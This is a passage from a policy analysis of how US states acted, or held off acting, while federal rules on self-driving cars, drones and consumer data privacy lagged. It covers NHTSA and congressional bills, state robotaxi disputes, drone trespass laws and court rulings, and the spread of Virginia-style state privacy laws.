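Thirteen years after its first advice to the states, NHTSA is at an early stage of writing standards for how self-driving cars behave. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, described the plan in an interview for Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The agency will first ask the public and the industry which "behavioral competencies" a car should have and how to test them, and it hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends. NHTSA is further along in removing old requirements. In June 2026 it proposed to stop requiring a manual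 brake pedal in driverless cars, which would help Tesla introduce its Cybercab, and it plans to review its mirror requirements too.

Congress has returned to the 2017 bargain with less agreement. On February 10, 2026, a House subcommittee approved a new SELF DRIVE Act by 12 votes to 11. The bill would set federal safety standards, allow cars without steering wheels and override state self-driving laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). Its sponsor, Ohio Republican Bob Latta, argues that the country lacks national safety standards and needs them. Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, withdrew as a co-sponsor and voted no, but predicted that both parties would eventually agree on a framework (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). In January, Brooks (2026) testified for the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, that some of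 the bills before the subcommittee were "anti-consumer gifts to industry" that would eliminate state and local protections.

Self-driving trucks have had an easier time. On May 22 the House transportation committee voted 62 to 2 for a large transportation bill that includes the first national framework for them. Representative Vince Fong, who wrote the framework, blamed "a confusing patchwork of state regulations" for holding the industry back (Rep. Vince Fong's office, 2026). That argument is stronger for trucks, which routinely cross state lines, than for taxis that operate only in Phoenix. But the committee vote was only a first step, and the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) wrote in June that it was unclear whether the House would agree on a bill for other vehicles or whether the Senate would take up the subject. In late July Representative Kevin Mullin of California introduced a narrower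 bill that would set national standards to stop robotaxis from obstructing emergency crews.

### Companies, unions and the states without robotaxis

In many fields, a company that dislikes a state bill asks the legislature to leave the matter to Congress. Robotaxi companies, however, have often needed states to act. Where state law does not yet allow driverless service, a stalled bill keeps them out of the market, so they lobby for a statute.

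In Illinois, for example, a bill by State Representative Kam Buckner to allow a pilot program with a limited number of cars is sitting in the House Rules Committee. Human drivers have been mapping Chicago's streets in Waymo's cars since February. The company said in *Waymo cars map Chicago while AV bill stalls* (Shepherd, 2026) that it was talking to officials and unions to "establish appropriate regulation" and wanted to invest in hundreds of local jobs. In Congress, an industry group that represents Waymo and carmakers pushed for the 2026 bill that would override state laws. These positions are consistent, because the companies want to operate in every state under one set of rules.

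The companies have not always wanted the same thing. When the Department of Transportation revised its guidance in 2017, some state bills would have given established carmakers an advantage in testing over technology firms such as Google and Uber. The department advised states against favoring carmakers because it had seen no evidence that experience building cars made a company better at testing automated ones.

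Several large states still do not allow driverless service, and the recorded reasons have little to do with waiting for Congress:

- **New York.** In February 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew a proposal to allow commercial robotaxis outside New York City. Reuters' *New York Governor Hochul pulls robotaxi pilot expansion proposal* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying that "the support was not there", and Newsday reports opposition from taxi drivers, labor groups and some legislators. The city's own trial, with eight Waymo cars, expired on March 31, according to Zipper (2026), in *Cities Like NYC Shouldn’t Fall For Robotaxi Hype*.
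- **Massachusetts.** The governor's office dropped a provision that would have legalized driverless ride services after a meeting with labor leaders. Wilkins (2026), in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, credits a new union that represents more than 70,000 app drivers.
- **Illinois.** Unions strongly oppose the cars. One of them, the SEIU, estimates that each car replaces about four human jobs.

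None of the three counts as deferral, judging by the earlier questions of who asked for the wait and what reason is on record. Drivers worried about their jobs wanted the delay, and a federal safety standard would not have reassured them. In Illinois, a Chicago group that campaigns for walking, cycling and transit wants cities to keep some control over robotaxis, and it objects to a single state law for the same reason that states object to a single federal one.

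Washington, D.C., which is not a state but writes its own traffic laws, may become the most detailed experiment. Rogers (2026), in *DC Bill Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*, describes a revised bill of November 9 that would limit each company to 200 cars and the city to 800, and give rideshare drivers the right to bargain collectively. The bill would make the company the legal driver of its cars. If the city's transportation department missed its deadline for deciding on a permit, the company would get the permit automatically. Even if the council passes the bill this year, Rogers doubts that paid service could start before 2028.

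### Whether the gap was worth having

Light called the states laboratories, and they have tried rules as different as Florida's open-door policy, Arizona's executive orders and California's permits. A New Jersey bill would go further and regulate the car itself, requiring driverless cars to carry lidar, a laser sensor, along with cameras. Popa (2026), in *New Jersey's robotaxi bill could ban Tesla over lidar*, says this would shut out Tesla's camera-only robotaxi. The 2017 House bill would have forbidden states to set design rules like this one. Whether or not the rule is a good one, carmakers have a fair complaint if one state's choice of sensor decides what they can build for everyone.

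California's freeway order is the best evidence for letting states act. If the SELF DRIVE Act had passed in 2017, Waymo could have argued that the order regulated the "performance" of its cars or restricted them unreasonably, and a court might have agreed. The DMV would at least have had to consider that risk. The patchwork of state rules also did not stop the industry from growing. Waymo now runs driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas without a federal standard.

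The gap in federal rules also reduced safety. Robotaxis have driven into construction zones, failed to stop for school buses and obstructed emergency crews. A federal test of driving behavior could cover such situations before a car carries passengers, but states have tended to discover these failures once the cars were already on the road. Most states have no agency as experienced as California's, and when Waymo stopped driving on freeways outside California, it did so voluntarily.

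Others think delay did the most harm. In Reason's *The war on self-driving cars will kill people* (2026), John Stossel cites data showing that Waymo's cars have far fewer injury and property damage claims and concludes that politicians who block them are causing deaths. Carney's *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?* (2026) blames lawyers who profit from crashes. In 2016, 37,461 people died on American roads, and human error plays a part in nearly all crashes. But the insurance data cover only Waymo and cannot be assumed to hold for its competitors, or for freeways, where Waymo began offering public rides only in November 2025.

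A federal law also might not have sped things up much. The 2017 House bill left licensing and registration to the states unless their rules unreasonably restricted the cars, so New York or Massachusetts might have kept robotaxis out for years while the courts decided what "unreasonably" meant.

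## Drones

When small drones became cheap enough for hobbyists, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) already regulated flight across the country, so state lawmakers had a better reason to wait than they had with self-driving cars. Congress also set a deadline, telling the FAA in February 2012 to integrate civilian drones into the national airspace by September 30, 2015. The FAA missed that deadline, and in December 2026 it missed another, for the rule that large-scale drone delivery depends on.

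### Who controls the air above a house

The FAA regulates flight safety and the efficient use of airspace. States keep their usual powers over property, trespass, privacy, land use and policing. A drone hovering forty feet above a backyard can raise all of these issues at once.

*Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2020), a legal study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives the fullest account of the dispute over low-altitude airspace. The FAA holds that it is responsible for air safety "from the ground up", and transportation officials told GAO that for drones the navigable airspace starts at "the blades of grass". Some states, cities and legal scholars disagree. Congress defined navigable airspace as the air above the minimum safe altitudes in FAA rules, but the FAA has never set a minimum altitude for drones.

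Landowners also have a claim to the air just above their property. In *United States v. Causby* (1946), the Supreme Court ruled on military planes that flew as low as 83 feet over a North Carolina chicken farm. About 150 chickens died after flying into the walls in fright. The Court rejected the old doctrine that a landowner owns the sky all the way up. But it held that the owner controls the "immediate reaches" above the land, without saying how high they go, and that the government had to pay for using them.

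For decades this hardly mattered, because FAA rules generally keep planes with pilots on board at least 500 feet up. Drones must generally stay below 400 feet, which puts them in the airspace the Court left undefined.

The limits of the FAA's role are clearer on privacy. The FAA told GAO that it has no power to regulate drones to protect privacy, and in 2016 it described doing so as an "overreach" of its mission. A state that waited for the FAA to deal with drones filming people in their yards was waiting for an agency that had declined to do so. As in the Arkansas electricity case, the states were free to act themselves.

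### From the 2012 law to the 2016 rule

The 2012 law kept most commercial drones on the ground until the FAA wrote rules for them, though the agency could approve individual operators in the meantime. The law dealt mainly with safety, and the Congressional Research Service's *Integration of Drones into Domestic Airspace* (2013) warned that the law left important legal questions largely unanswered, including those about flights over or near private property.

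State legislators began considering drone bills in large numbers in 2013. The California Senate Rules Committee's *Bill Analysis* (2015) lists two early California bills. One would have required police to get a warrant before using a drone, but it died in an Assembly committee. The other would have required drones to carry identifying information, but its author canceled the hearing. Neither record mentions federal action. Congress had passed no law on drone privacy by March 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Domestic Drones and Privacy* (2015).

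The FAA proposed its rule for small drones in February 2015, three years after the law. When the September deadline passed, an FAA spokesperson promised that a final rule would come in 2016 and said the agency had already granted more than 1,700 exemptions to commercial operators (Vegetable Growers News, 2015).

On December 17, 2015, the FAA published its *State and Local Regulation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Fact Sheet*, which reported that about 45 states had considered restrictions on drones that year. The FAA asked states to consult it before limiting altitudes or flight paths or banning drones from an area, and told them not to require their own registration without its approval. It accepted that states could require police to get warrants to use drones, outlaw voyeurism by drone, and ban hunting with drones or arming them.

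The final rule, known as Part 107, came in June 2016. It covers drones under 55 pounds. At first it generally allowed them to fly only by day, below 400 feet, within sight of the operator or a designated observer, and away from people who weren't involved in the flight. The FAA wrote at the time that state laws on land use, privacy and trespass were generally not subject to federal regulation.

GAO counted 46 states that had adopted at least one drone measure by 2019. The count includes resolutions and executive orders, and some measures were meant to attract the industry, such as by stopping cities from restricting drones. Privacy was one of the most common subjects of the state laws. Height limits over private land were more contentious, and the fight over them in California shows what the industry wanted.

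### Governor Brown's veto, 2015

SB 142, by State Senator Hannah-Beth Jackson, would have made it a trespass to fly a drone less than 350 feet above someone's land without permission. The landowner could have claimed the rental value of the airspace or the operator's benefit from using it, whichever was greater. Jackson wanted to keep cameras away from windows and backyards while leaving drones a corridor between 350 and 500 feet.

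Analysts for the California Assembly Committee on Judiciary were skeptical of the bill. Their *Bill Analysis* (2015) pointed out that the state capitol is 247 feet high, so a drone 100 feet above its dome could still be trespassing. They could not see how a court would put a value on a few seconds of airspace, and they suggested a line closer to 100 feet and a fixed fine. The bill also did not require the drone to have spied on anyone or disturbed anything. The analysts noted that the FAA's proposed rule might preempt state law. The FAA's eventual 400-foot ceiling would have cut Jackson's corridor to 50 feet.

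The bill's supporters included the state's police chiefs and a privacy group. The drone maker DJI, the camera company GoPro, Amazon, Google, the California Chamber of Commerce and several technology associations opposed it, Fortune (2015) reported. News photographers also asked for a veto, saying the bill would be impossible to obey or enforce, according to the Los Angeles Times (2015).

The Association for Unmanned Vehicle Systems International (AUVSI), the industry's main trade group, said its members wanted the FAA to regulate them. It asked for an exemption for any operator with an FAA authorization. The exemption would have worked like a federal-equivalence clause, with the important difference that the FAA's approval, which concerned safety, would have excused operators from a state rule about property and privacy.

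Both chambers passed the bill comfortably, but Governor Jerry Brown vetoed it on September 9, 2015, three weeks before the federal deadline. Brown (2015) objected that it would create liability "whether or not anyone's privacy was violated" and expose people to "burdensome litigation and new causes of action". He mentioned the FAA only once in the message, when he listed "the FAA-approved commercial user" among those who might be sued. He did not mention the coming federal rule or suggest that the subject was a federal matter. He ended by proposing to "look at this more carefully".

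The best-known drone veto delayed state legislation, but Brown's message suggests that he was not deferring to the federal government. He signed AB 856 that fall, which supports this reading. The law makes a person liable for entering the airspace over someone's land without permission in order to film or record private activity in an offensive way. It addresses the spying that worried Jackson and sets no height threshold, so it is much less likely to conflict with the FAA's rules.

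### Newton's ordinance in court

Newton, Massachusetts, went further than California. In December 2016 its city council required owners to register their drones with the city. It also banned flights beyond the operator's sight, flights over city property without permission, and flights below 400 feet over private land without the owner's consent. The penalty was a warning and then a $50 fine. Michael Singer, a resident with an FAA drone certificate, sued.

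Judge William Young struck down all four provisions on September 21, 2017, in *Singer v. City of Newton* (Young, 2017). He rejected Singer's argument that federal law occupied the whole field, because the FAA had said that some aspects of drone use might be best handled locally. He found instead that the provisions conflicted with particular federal rules. The FAA kept drones below 400 feet and Newton required permission below 400 feet, so nobody could fly anywhere in the city without a landowner's consent. Young called this "an essential ban on drone use".

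Congress had forbidden the FAA to make rules for model aircraft, and an appeals court had just thrown out the FAA's registration of hobby drones on that ground. Newton argued that this left a gap in registration for cities to fill. Young did not decide whether it did, because Newton had tried to register every drone, including commercial ones. He did give weight to the FAA's 2015 fact sheet, even though it was not a formal rule. Federal advice to the states can therefore have some legal force when a court treats it as the agency's interpretation of its own regulations.

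The parts of the ordinance that Singer had not challenged stayed in force, including its ban on drone surveillance. Young told the city it could redraft the rest. Newton appealed and then dropped the appeal, according to Rupprecht Law, a drone law firm. The ruling binds no other court, and as the Daily Journal observed, it did not settle how low federal airspace extends.

### The uniform law that nobody could agree on

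States can avoid a patchwork of laws without waiting for Congress. The Uniform Law Commission, whose members the states appoint, drafts model laws that legislatures can adopt word for word. In late 2017 it began work on a model law about drones and trespass, and its committee produced nine drafts between March 2018 and June 2019.

The committee could choose between two existing rules. Under ordinary trespass law, sending an object into the air just above someone's land is a trespass even if it does no harm. Under the later rule for aircraft, a flight is a trespass only if it enters the "immediate reaches" of the air above the land and "interferes substantially" with the use of the land. The industry prefers the aircraft rule because a small, quiet drone rarely interferes substantially with the use of land.

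The first four drafts followed the ordinary rule by drawing a line at 100 or 200 feet. The industry objected that the line would interfere with the FAA's exclusive role in air safety and that nobody on the ground could judge a drone's height. PJ Media's *Amazon, Drone Groups Object to Anti-Trespassing Proposal* (2018) reported that Amazon and several drone groups argued it would "foster endless litigation" and would not reduce the patchwork. When asked what height would be acceptable, an industry representative answered "zero", according to one commenter.

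In July 2018 the chief lawyers of the Department of Transportation and the FAA also objected to a 200-foot "exclusion zone," writing that no official position of either agency supported it and that such a rule would be in tension with decades of court decisions. They did not propose a different boundary. Two years earlier the FAA had described trespass as a matter for the states.

In 2019 the committee switched to the aircraft rule and listed twelve factors for judges to weigh. The industry now praised the draft as a "thoughtful, reasoned set of compromises", but property lawyers objected strongly. Henry Smith, a Harvard professor leading a restatement of American property law, complained that flying a drone one inch above the grass would not count as ordinary trespass. The commission withdrew the draft in July 2019 and suspended the work in January 2020.

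| Proposal | Consent needed below | Must the owner show harm? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 142, 2015 | 350 feet | No | Vetoed |
| Newton ordinance, 2016 | 400 feet | No | Struck down |
| Model law, 2018 drafts | 100 or 200 feet | No | Abandoned |
| Model law, 2019 drafts | No fixed height | Yes, substantial interference | Withdrawn |

The drone industry sincerely objected to the patchwork of laws, but that was not its only concern. It fought a uniform state law when the draft favored landowners and supported one when the draft favored operators. It consistently opposed any fixed height below which drones would need landowners' permission, no matter who set it. It had a practical reason, since a delivery drone crossing a town at 200 feet would pass over hundreds of properties and could not ask every owner.

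Some states had set altitude thresholds anyway, including 400 feet in Oregon and 250 feet in Nevada, according to the committee's commentary. Such laws can still be challenged, particularly by businesses. In 2023 the FAA replaced its fact sheet with a longer one and warned that a law valid for hobbyists may be preempted for commercial operators (FAA, 2023). One reason is the Airline Deregulation Act, which bars state laws that significantly affect the prices, routes or services of certain interstate carriers. By 2023 at least 44 states had drone laws, according to Jones Day's *FAA Updates Its Stance on Preemption of State and Local Drone Laws* (2023).

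### Who may stop a threatening drone

States had far less choice about stopping a dangerous drone. Federal law treats a drone as an aircraft, and in 2020 only certain federal agencies had clear authority to jam or bring one down. Those agencies protected events such as the Super Bowl, but city officials told GAO that they could not cover every large gathering, and some wanted state agencies to have the same authority. The city officials also acknowledged that a disabled drone can fall on people and that some equipment disrupts nearby cell phones. Justice Department officials wanted state and local police to complete a federal certification course before stopping drones themselves.

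A state could still protect its own emergency crews from lawsuits. A 2015 California bill would have shielded firefighters and other responders who damaged a drone that was interfering with their work, but Brown vetoed it too.

The gap became national news in late 2024, when people in New Jersey reported mysterious drones at night for several weeks. Federal agencies concluded that the sightings were a mix of lawful drones, airplanes, helicopters and stars. State police could investigate but had no authority to bring a drone down, and state officials pressed Washington to change that. In December 2025, more than five years after the cities had raised the problem with GAO, Congress passed an annual defense bill that allows trained state and local officers to act against drones that pose a credible threat. This is the clearest example in drone policy of a federal decision that states needed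 and could not have made themselves.

### Flying out of sight

The 2016 rule limited businesses most by requiring operators to keep the drone in sight, because a delivery service cannot station a person along every route. The FAA has approved companies one at a time. In 2019 it certified Wing, a sister company of Google, and UPS's drone subsidiary as air carriers, and in 2020 it gave Amazon a certificate to operate within a test range.

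A general rule, Part 108, would make drone flights beyond the operator's line of sight routine. In *Beyond Line of Sight*, Badgi (2026) expects it to help emergency response and infrastructure inspection as well as delivery. Congress gave the FAA until December 7, 2026, to finish the rule. By the end of November, the draft had spent 143 days in White House review, according to an investors' newsletter, *The FAA Has Seven Days Left on Its Drone Rule* (Gayed, 2026). The review was still going on the day after the deadline, according to *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026).

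Companies have also had to wait for the federal government, and industry officials interviewed for Aviation Week's *Waypoint* see the coming rule as only a starting point for flying at commercial scale. Once the rule is in place, many more drones will cross private land at heights where *Causby* may still give the owner a claim. A state legislature that has put off deciding what counts as a trespass will then face opposition from a larger industry when it takes up the question.

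## Privacy

Congress has passed privacy laws for particular kinds of records, such as credit reports and video rentals, but no general law protecting personal data. In 2017 it canceled privacy rules for internet providers, and legislators in many states tried to replace them, mostly without success. A year later, the threat of a ballot measure pushed California into passing a general privacy law. Twenty-two more states have since passed their own, most of them less strict than California's and in a form that technology companies came to support.

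### The rules that Congress canceled

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and internet networks, adopted privacy rules for internet providers in 2016. The rules would have required providers to get customers' permission before collecting and sharing data such as browsing history, app use, location and health details, according to The IT Law Wiki's *Privacy Legislation Related to Internet Service Providers*. Providers argued that the rules would burden them and hold back innovation. President Trump signed the repeal in April 2017, before the rules had taken effect.

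MultiState (2017) counted 50 state bills on Internet privacy that year, in 22 states, and found that only Nevada and Montana enacted any. Nevada's bill was much weaker than the FCC's rules. JURIST's *Nevada senate approves Internet privacy bill* (2017) reported that it required providers to disclose what kinds of personal information they collected, which is a lighter duty than asking permission.

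Pew Charitable Trusts' *States Stumble on Internet Privacy* (2018) lists a different pair of states, Minnesota in 2017 and Nevada in 2018, as having passed laws that require providers to ask before disclosing customers' information. Both laws are older than the repeal. A 2018 Minnesota bill would have amended a privacy chapter already in the state's 2016 statutes, and a 2017 table on the Oregon Legislature's website lists both states' provisions as already passed.

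Washington State's House passed a bill on internet providers by 87 votes to 10, but it did not become law that year. In Virginia, State Senator Jennifer Wexton proposed that the state buy internet service only from companies that met certain privacy standards. A committee rejected the bill in January 2018 after several providers testified against it. Wexton told Pew that there had been a long line of corporate lobbyists and "no matching force speaking up for consumers".

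### California's AB 375

Ed Chau, a Democratic assemblyman, wrote AB 375 to put parts of the repealed FCC order into California law, according to King & Spalding's *Proposed California Broadband Internet Privacy Act Put On Ice* (2017). The bill required providers to get opt-in consent before using or disclosing customers' sensitive data. It also went further than the FCC by banning "pay-for-privacy" prices, which charge customers more if they refuse targeted advertising, according to MediaPost's *Broadband Privacy Bill Stalls In California*.

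The bill needed approval from three committees in the California Senate. The Rules Committee let it proceed by 3 votes to 2 on September 12, 2017, according to New America's *The California Legislature is Trying to Run Out the Clock* (2017). The session ended that Friday without a Senate vote.

Nearly every large provider, including AT&T, Comcast, Verizon and T-Mobile, had signed a letter against the bill. Facebook and Google signed it as well, Consumerist's *California ISP Privacy Bill Stalls Out After Heavy Pushback From Industry* (2017) reported, although Chau had aimed the bill at internet providers. The opponents told legislators several things:

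- The California Chamber of Commerce said the bill would create "cumbersome, uncertain, and vague regulation" and objected to a "single-state approach".
- Industry groups said that opt-in rules would bury customers in pop-up windows.
- ITIF, a technology policy think tank, called the bill unnecessary in ITIF's *Good Riddance* (2017).

The digital rights group EFF, which supported the bill, said the campaign also ran false social media advertisements about cybersecurity. State Senator Hannah-Beth Jackson, who wrote the drone bill that Governor Brown vetoed in 2015, told Pew that the companies were "afraid of regulation" because they made so much money from people's information.

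The failure of AB 375 is poor evidence that California's legislators were waiting for Congress. The chamber's complaint about a single-state approach implies that a national rule would have been better, but the providers had just lobbied against a national rule, and no other was on its way. They opposed the same requirement at both the state and federal levels.

### Why Maine acted in 2019

Maine legislators heard testimony on a similar bill in May 2017 but did not pass it. Two years later they passed LD 946, which Governor Janet Mills signed. The law bars broadband providers from using, disclosing or selling customers' personal information without express consent. The Benton Institute's *Governor of Maine signs nation’s strictest internet privacy protection bill* traces the law to the FCC's 2016 rules.

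One reason for the change was that the FCC had withdrawn further. In *Maine L.D. 946*, Gigi Sohn, who worked on the 2016 rules as an adviser to the FCC's chairman, told the committee that in 2017 providers could still plausibly argue that the FCC had authority over their privacy practices under the Communications Act of 1934. She said that argument no longer held as of December 14, 2017. That day the FCC repealed its net neutrality rules, which had required providers to treat all internet traffic equally, and gave up much of its power over them. Mills had also just replaced a Republican governor, so the change of party may have mattered as much as the change in federal law.

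Maine's chambers of commerce opposed the state's ISP privacy bill, according to Malwarebytes' *Maine inches closer to shutting down ISP pay-for-privacy schemes* (2019). They warned of a patchwork of state laws in which a resident might have to opt in at home and opt out on vacation. They also said the bill did not go far enough, because it left out websites and apps. The second objection has some force, since Google and Facebook may know as much about a customer as the customer's internet provider does. But Maine still has no general privacy law covering such companies, so if legislators had held out for a broader bill in 2019, the state would now have neither a general law nor the ISP law.

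In 2025 the legislature considered repealing the law. In *Testimony Regarding L.D. 1284*, Santorelli (2025) argued that the law should be repealed because a law aimed only at providers does not fit how companies now collect data. As of June 2026, the legislature had not repealed it.

"When the federal government stands down, the states must step up," Sohn (2019) wrote in *Gigi Sohn Statement on Passage of Maine Broadband Privacy Bill*. She hoped Maine's law would push Congress to act. State exhaust rules once did so, but seven years after Maine's law, Congress has not passed a general privacy law.

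### A ballot measure in California

Californians can put a proposed law on the ballot by collecting enough signatures, which lets a measure bypass the committees where bills like AB 375 die. Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco housing financier, backed a ballot measure on consumer privacy. By May 2018 its supporters had raised $2.4 million, and opponents led by the state chamber and large internet companies had raised about $1 million. Facebook had given $200,000 to the opposition, according to Government Technology. It left the opposition in mid-April, after its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified to Congress about Russian activity on the site. The company said it would instead support "reasonable privacy measures in California."

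Companies had good reason to prefer a law written by the legislature, because California lawmakers generally cannot amend a statute that voters have passed unless the statute allows it. In June 2018 the legislature passed the California Consumer Privacy Act, and Mactaggart withdrew the ballot measure. Lawmakers put the Act's text into AB 375, which was still available because California's sessions last two years.

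The new AB 375 covered businesses in general, including Facebook and Google, but it dropped opt-in consent for most purposes. Californians can tell a business to stop selling their data, but the business doesn't have to ask first. Californians can sue only in limited cases, such as data breaches.

### Washington's bill and Virginia's law

By 2019, legislators in at least 25 states had introduced consumer privacy bills, according to NCSL's *2019 State Legislation Related to Consumer Data Privacy* (2019). Technology companies started to offer their own bill. Caitriona Fitzgerald, deputy director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, told a House subcommittee that many state privacy laws closely follow a model that large technology companies first drafted (*Testimony of Caitriona Fitzgerald*, 2026). Fitzgerald relied partly on investigations by Reuters and Politico.

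The model first appeared in Washington State in 2019 and failed. Later versions also failed, mainly because the two chambers could not agree on whether consumers should be able to sue companies themselves. Fitzgerald said a lobbyist for a large technology company encouraged a Virginia lawmaker to introduce a similar bill. Virginia passed it within weeks in early 2021, without a fight over consumer lawsuits. Three years earlier, internet companies had gone to the same capitol to defeat Wexton's bill.

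Three features made the Virginia law acceptable to business. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and companies have a right to cure, meaning they can avoid a penalty by fixing a violation within a set time. The law also requires consent only for sensitive data, such as health information, and leaves people to opt out of the sale of other data. Washington State's legislators would not accept enforcement by the attorney general alone, and the state still has no general privacy law. It did pass the My Health My Data Act, which StateScoop counts among the stronger state protections (Quinlan 2026, *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*).

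Other states copied Virginia. In Kentucky, State Senator Whitney Westerfield, a Republican, introduced a stronger bill. He told Vermont legislators in 2024 that Kentucky's chamber of commerce, advised by companies such as AT&T and Amazon, had demanded that the bill not advance. Kentucky enacted a different bill that year, over the objections of Consumer Reports. By Fitzgerald's count, lobbying groups that the companies fund have succeeded with the Virginia model in more than twenty states.

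### Oklahoma

Collin Walke, a Democrat in the Oklahoma House from 2016 to 2022, spent several years trying to pass a general privacy law. Supporters regularly argued that Oklahoma had to act because Congress would not, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. "If our federal delegation is unwilling to act, the states absolutely must," Walke told IAPP in 2025, when Congress was debating a ban on state AI laws. The case for deferral also starts from an inactive Congress but concludes that states should wait.

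Oklahoma passed its first consumer data privacy law, SB 546, in 2026, after Walke had left office. Governor Kevin Stitt signed it on March 20. Oklahoma Business Voice's *Oklahoma enacts Virginia‑style consumer data privacy law* (2026), published by the State Chamber, reports that residents can see, correct and delete their data and opt out of its sale, and that only the attorney general can enforce those rights. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes the law as "business-friendly", with a narrow definition of selling data and a mandatory right to cure. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Oklahoma Enacts Comprehensive Privacy Law* (2026), it "breaks little, if any, new ground". Oklahoma eventually acted without Congress, but it passed a law that business could easily accept.

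### How many laws there are, and how strong

According to *CCIA Report Highlights Expanding State Privacy Regulation* (Jones, 2026), 23 states have passed comprehensive privacy laws, four of them in 2026. Nineteen of the laws are in force. Oklahoma's and Louisiana's take effect on January 1, 2027, Alabama's on May 1 of that year, and Vermont's in 2028.

Some lists, such as Byte Back (2026), reach 24 states by including Florida, whose law covers only companies that have more than $1 billion in revenue and either earn most of it from online advertising, sell a smart speaker or run a very large app store.

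The best-known grading of these laws comes from EPIC and the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group. They gave Virginia's an F. Fitzgerald told the subcommittee what EPIC wants from a privacy law:

- a strict limit on how much data companies collect, which privacy lawyers call data minimization
- stronger protection for sensitive data
- limits on discriminatory uses of data
- robust enforcement, including by private lawsuits

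The Virginia model does worst by EPIC's standards on limiting data collection. Companies following it may collect whatever is "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" for the purposes they have disclosed, so they can collect more by listing more purposes. Connecticut's law works the same way, and the state's attorney general has called this an "exploitable standard". Fitzgerald gave the example of her eight-year-old son's soccer leagues, each of which makes her download a new app to see the schedule and accept its terms, or he can't play. Maryland's law is stricter, allowing companies to collect only what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide the product or service the consumer asked for.

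EPIC is independent of the companies but not neutral, since it campaigned against many of these laws. Still, Davis Wright Tremaine, which advises businesses, also puts Virginia's law in the business-friendly group. The provisions themselves are easier to check than a letter grade. Fitzgerald counted them in June 2026, when 22 states had laws on EPIC's list:

| Provision | States |
|---|---|
| Companies must assess the risks of some uses of data | 19 |
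| Companies must honor a browser setting that opts out of data sales on every site | 12 |
| Consumers can learn which companies, or kinds of companies, received their data | 4 |
| Ban on selling at least some kinds of sensitive data | 4 |
| Ban on selling any sensitive data | 1 (Maryland) |

Virginia is one of the four states that ban some sales of sensitive data, because it has tightened its law since 2021. Other states have also tightened theirs. In 2026, Delaware's governor signed amendments that stop companies from selling sensitive data unless the sale is strictly necessary for something the consumer requested. The advertising industry opposed the amendments, according to MediaPost's *Delaware Governor Signs Law Restricting Sale Of Sensitive Data* (2026). A weak first law can therefore lead to a better one, which is a point in favor of the states that passed what they could.

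California's legislature passed a ban on selling sensitive data, but the governor vetoed it, calling a "categorical ban" a step too far, according to Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales*. The governor objected to the bill's breadth, not to acting before Congress.

### A patchwork that companies can manage

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, the trade group that counted 23 laws, argues that their differences raise costs and create uncertainty. But many of the lawyers who help companies comply think the laws are broadly alike. *Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026), by the legal scholar Daniel Solove, finds "more commonalities than divergences" among them. Almost all the laws give people the right to see, correct and delete their data and to opt out of targeted advertising. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expects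 companies that already comply with other states' laws to be ready for Oklahoma's.

In 2025 Ben Rossen, a lawyer at OpenAI, called the patchwork of state privacy laws "not ideal" but "manageable" because the laws share concepts and provisions. He doubted that state AI rules would converge in the same way.

State privacy laws resemble each other partly because companies spent years promoting one model, which left consumers somewhat worse off. States can make their laws more uniform without Congress, as lawyers tried to do with a uniform drone law, but this is easier when the industry supports the text.

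The laws may now be moving apart. Delaware's amendments cut the number of residents whose data brings a company under the law from 35,000 to 10,000. They also require companies to investigate the outside firms that receive their data, a requirement no other state has, according to *State Privacy Patchwork Expands Again*, a November 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley. Changes like these will affect small and medium-sized companies most. If more states follow Delaware and Maryland, the industry's complaint will be stronger than it was when nearly every state was copying Virginia.

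### Why Congress has not replaced them

Companies that fought a federal privacy rule in 2017 now want a federal law, provided that it overrides the states. Congress has considered three major bills since 2022:

| | American Data Privacy and Protection Act, 2022 | American Privacy Rights Act, 2024 | SECURE Data Act, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backers | Both parties | Both parties, in both chambers | House Republicans |
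| Could individuals sue? | Yes, for court orders and actual losses | Yes, on similar terms | No |
| State laws displaced | Yes, with some exceptions | Very broadly, including stricter laws | Any that "relates to" the bill's provisions |
| Progress | House committee approved it, 53–2 | Never reached the House floor | Subcommittee hearing in June 2026 |

The 2022 bill came closest. EPIC disliked its preemption of state laws but supported it, and thought its rules were stronger than most of those laws. But David Saunders, a privacy lawyer, told Quinlan that lawmakers from California and some other states did not want to lose their own laws. The House never voted on the bill.

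In 2024 the leaders of the Senate and House commerce committees, a Democrat and a Republican, tried again to pass a federal privacy law. Their bill would have overridden Illinois's biometric data law and Washington's health data law, both stricter than most state privacy laws. House Republican leaders objected to the bill, Nexstar (2026) reported. Compromise tends to break down over preemption and enforcement, according to Biometric Update's *US House committee signals comprehensive privacy push next spring*.

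Those two disputes are linked. A member of Congress from a state with a strong law will accept preemption only if the federal law is at least as strong, which in practice means strict limits and some right to sue. Businesses want preemption largely to escape such rules. Each new state law makes a deal harder to reach, since it gives companies another reason to want preemption and another delegation in Congress a law to protect.

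The SECURE Data Act, which Representative John Joyce of Pennsylvania introduced in April 2026, largely abandons the bargain. It gives people the rights to see, correct and delete their data and to opt out of its sale, and it requires consent for sensitive data. Like the Virginia model, it lets companies collect what they need for any purpose they disclose. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general would enforce it, but only after giving a company 45 days to fix a violation. The bill would not make companies honor the browser opt-out setting that twelve states require, but it would give the Commerce Secretary three years to report on whether the setting is feasible.

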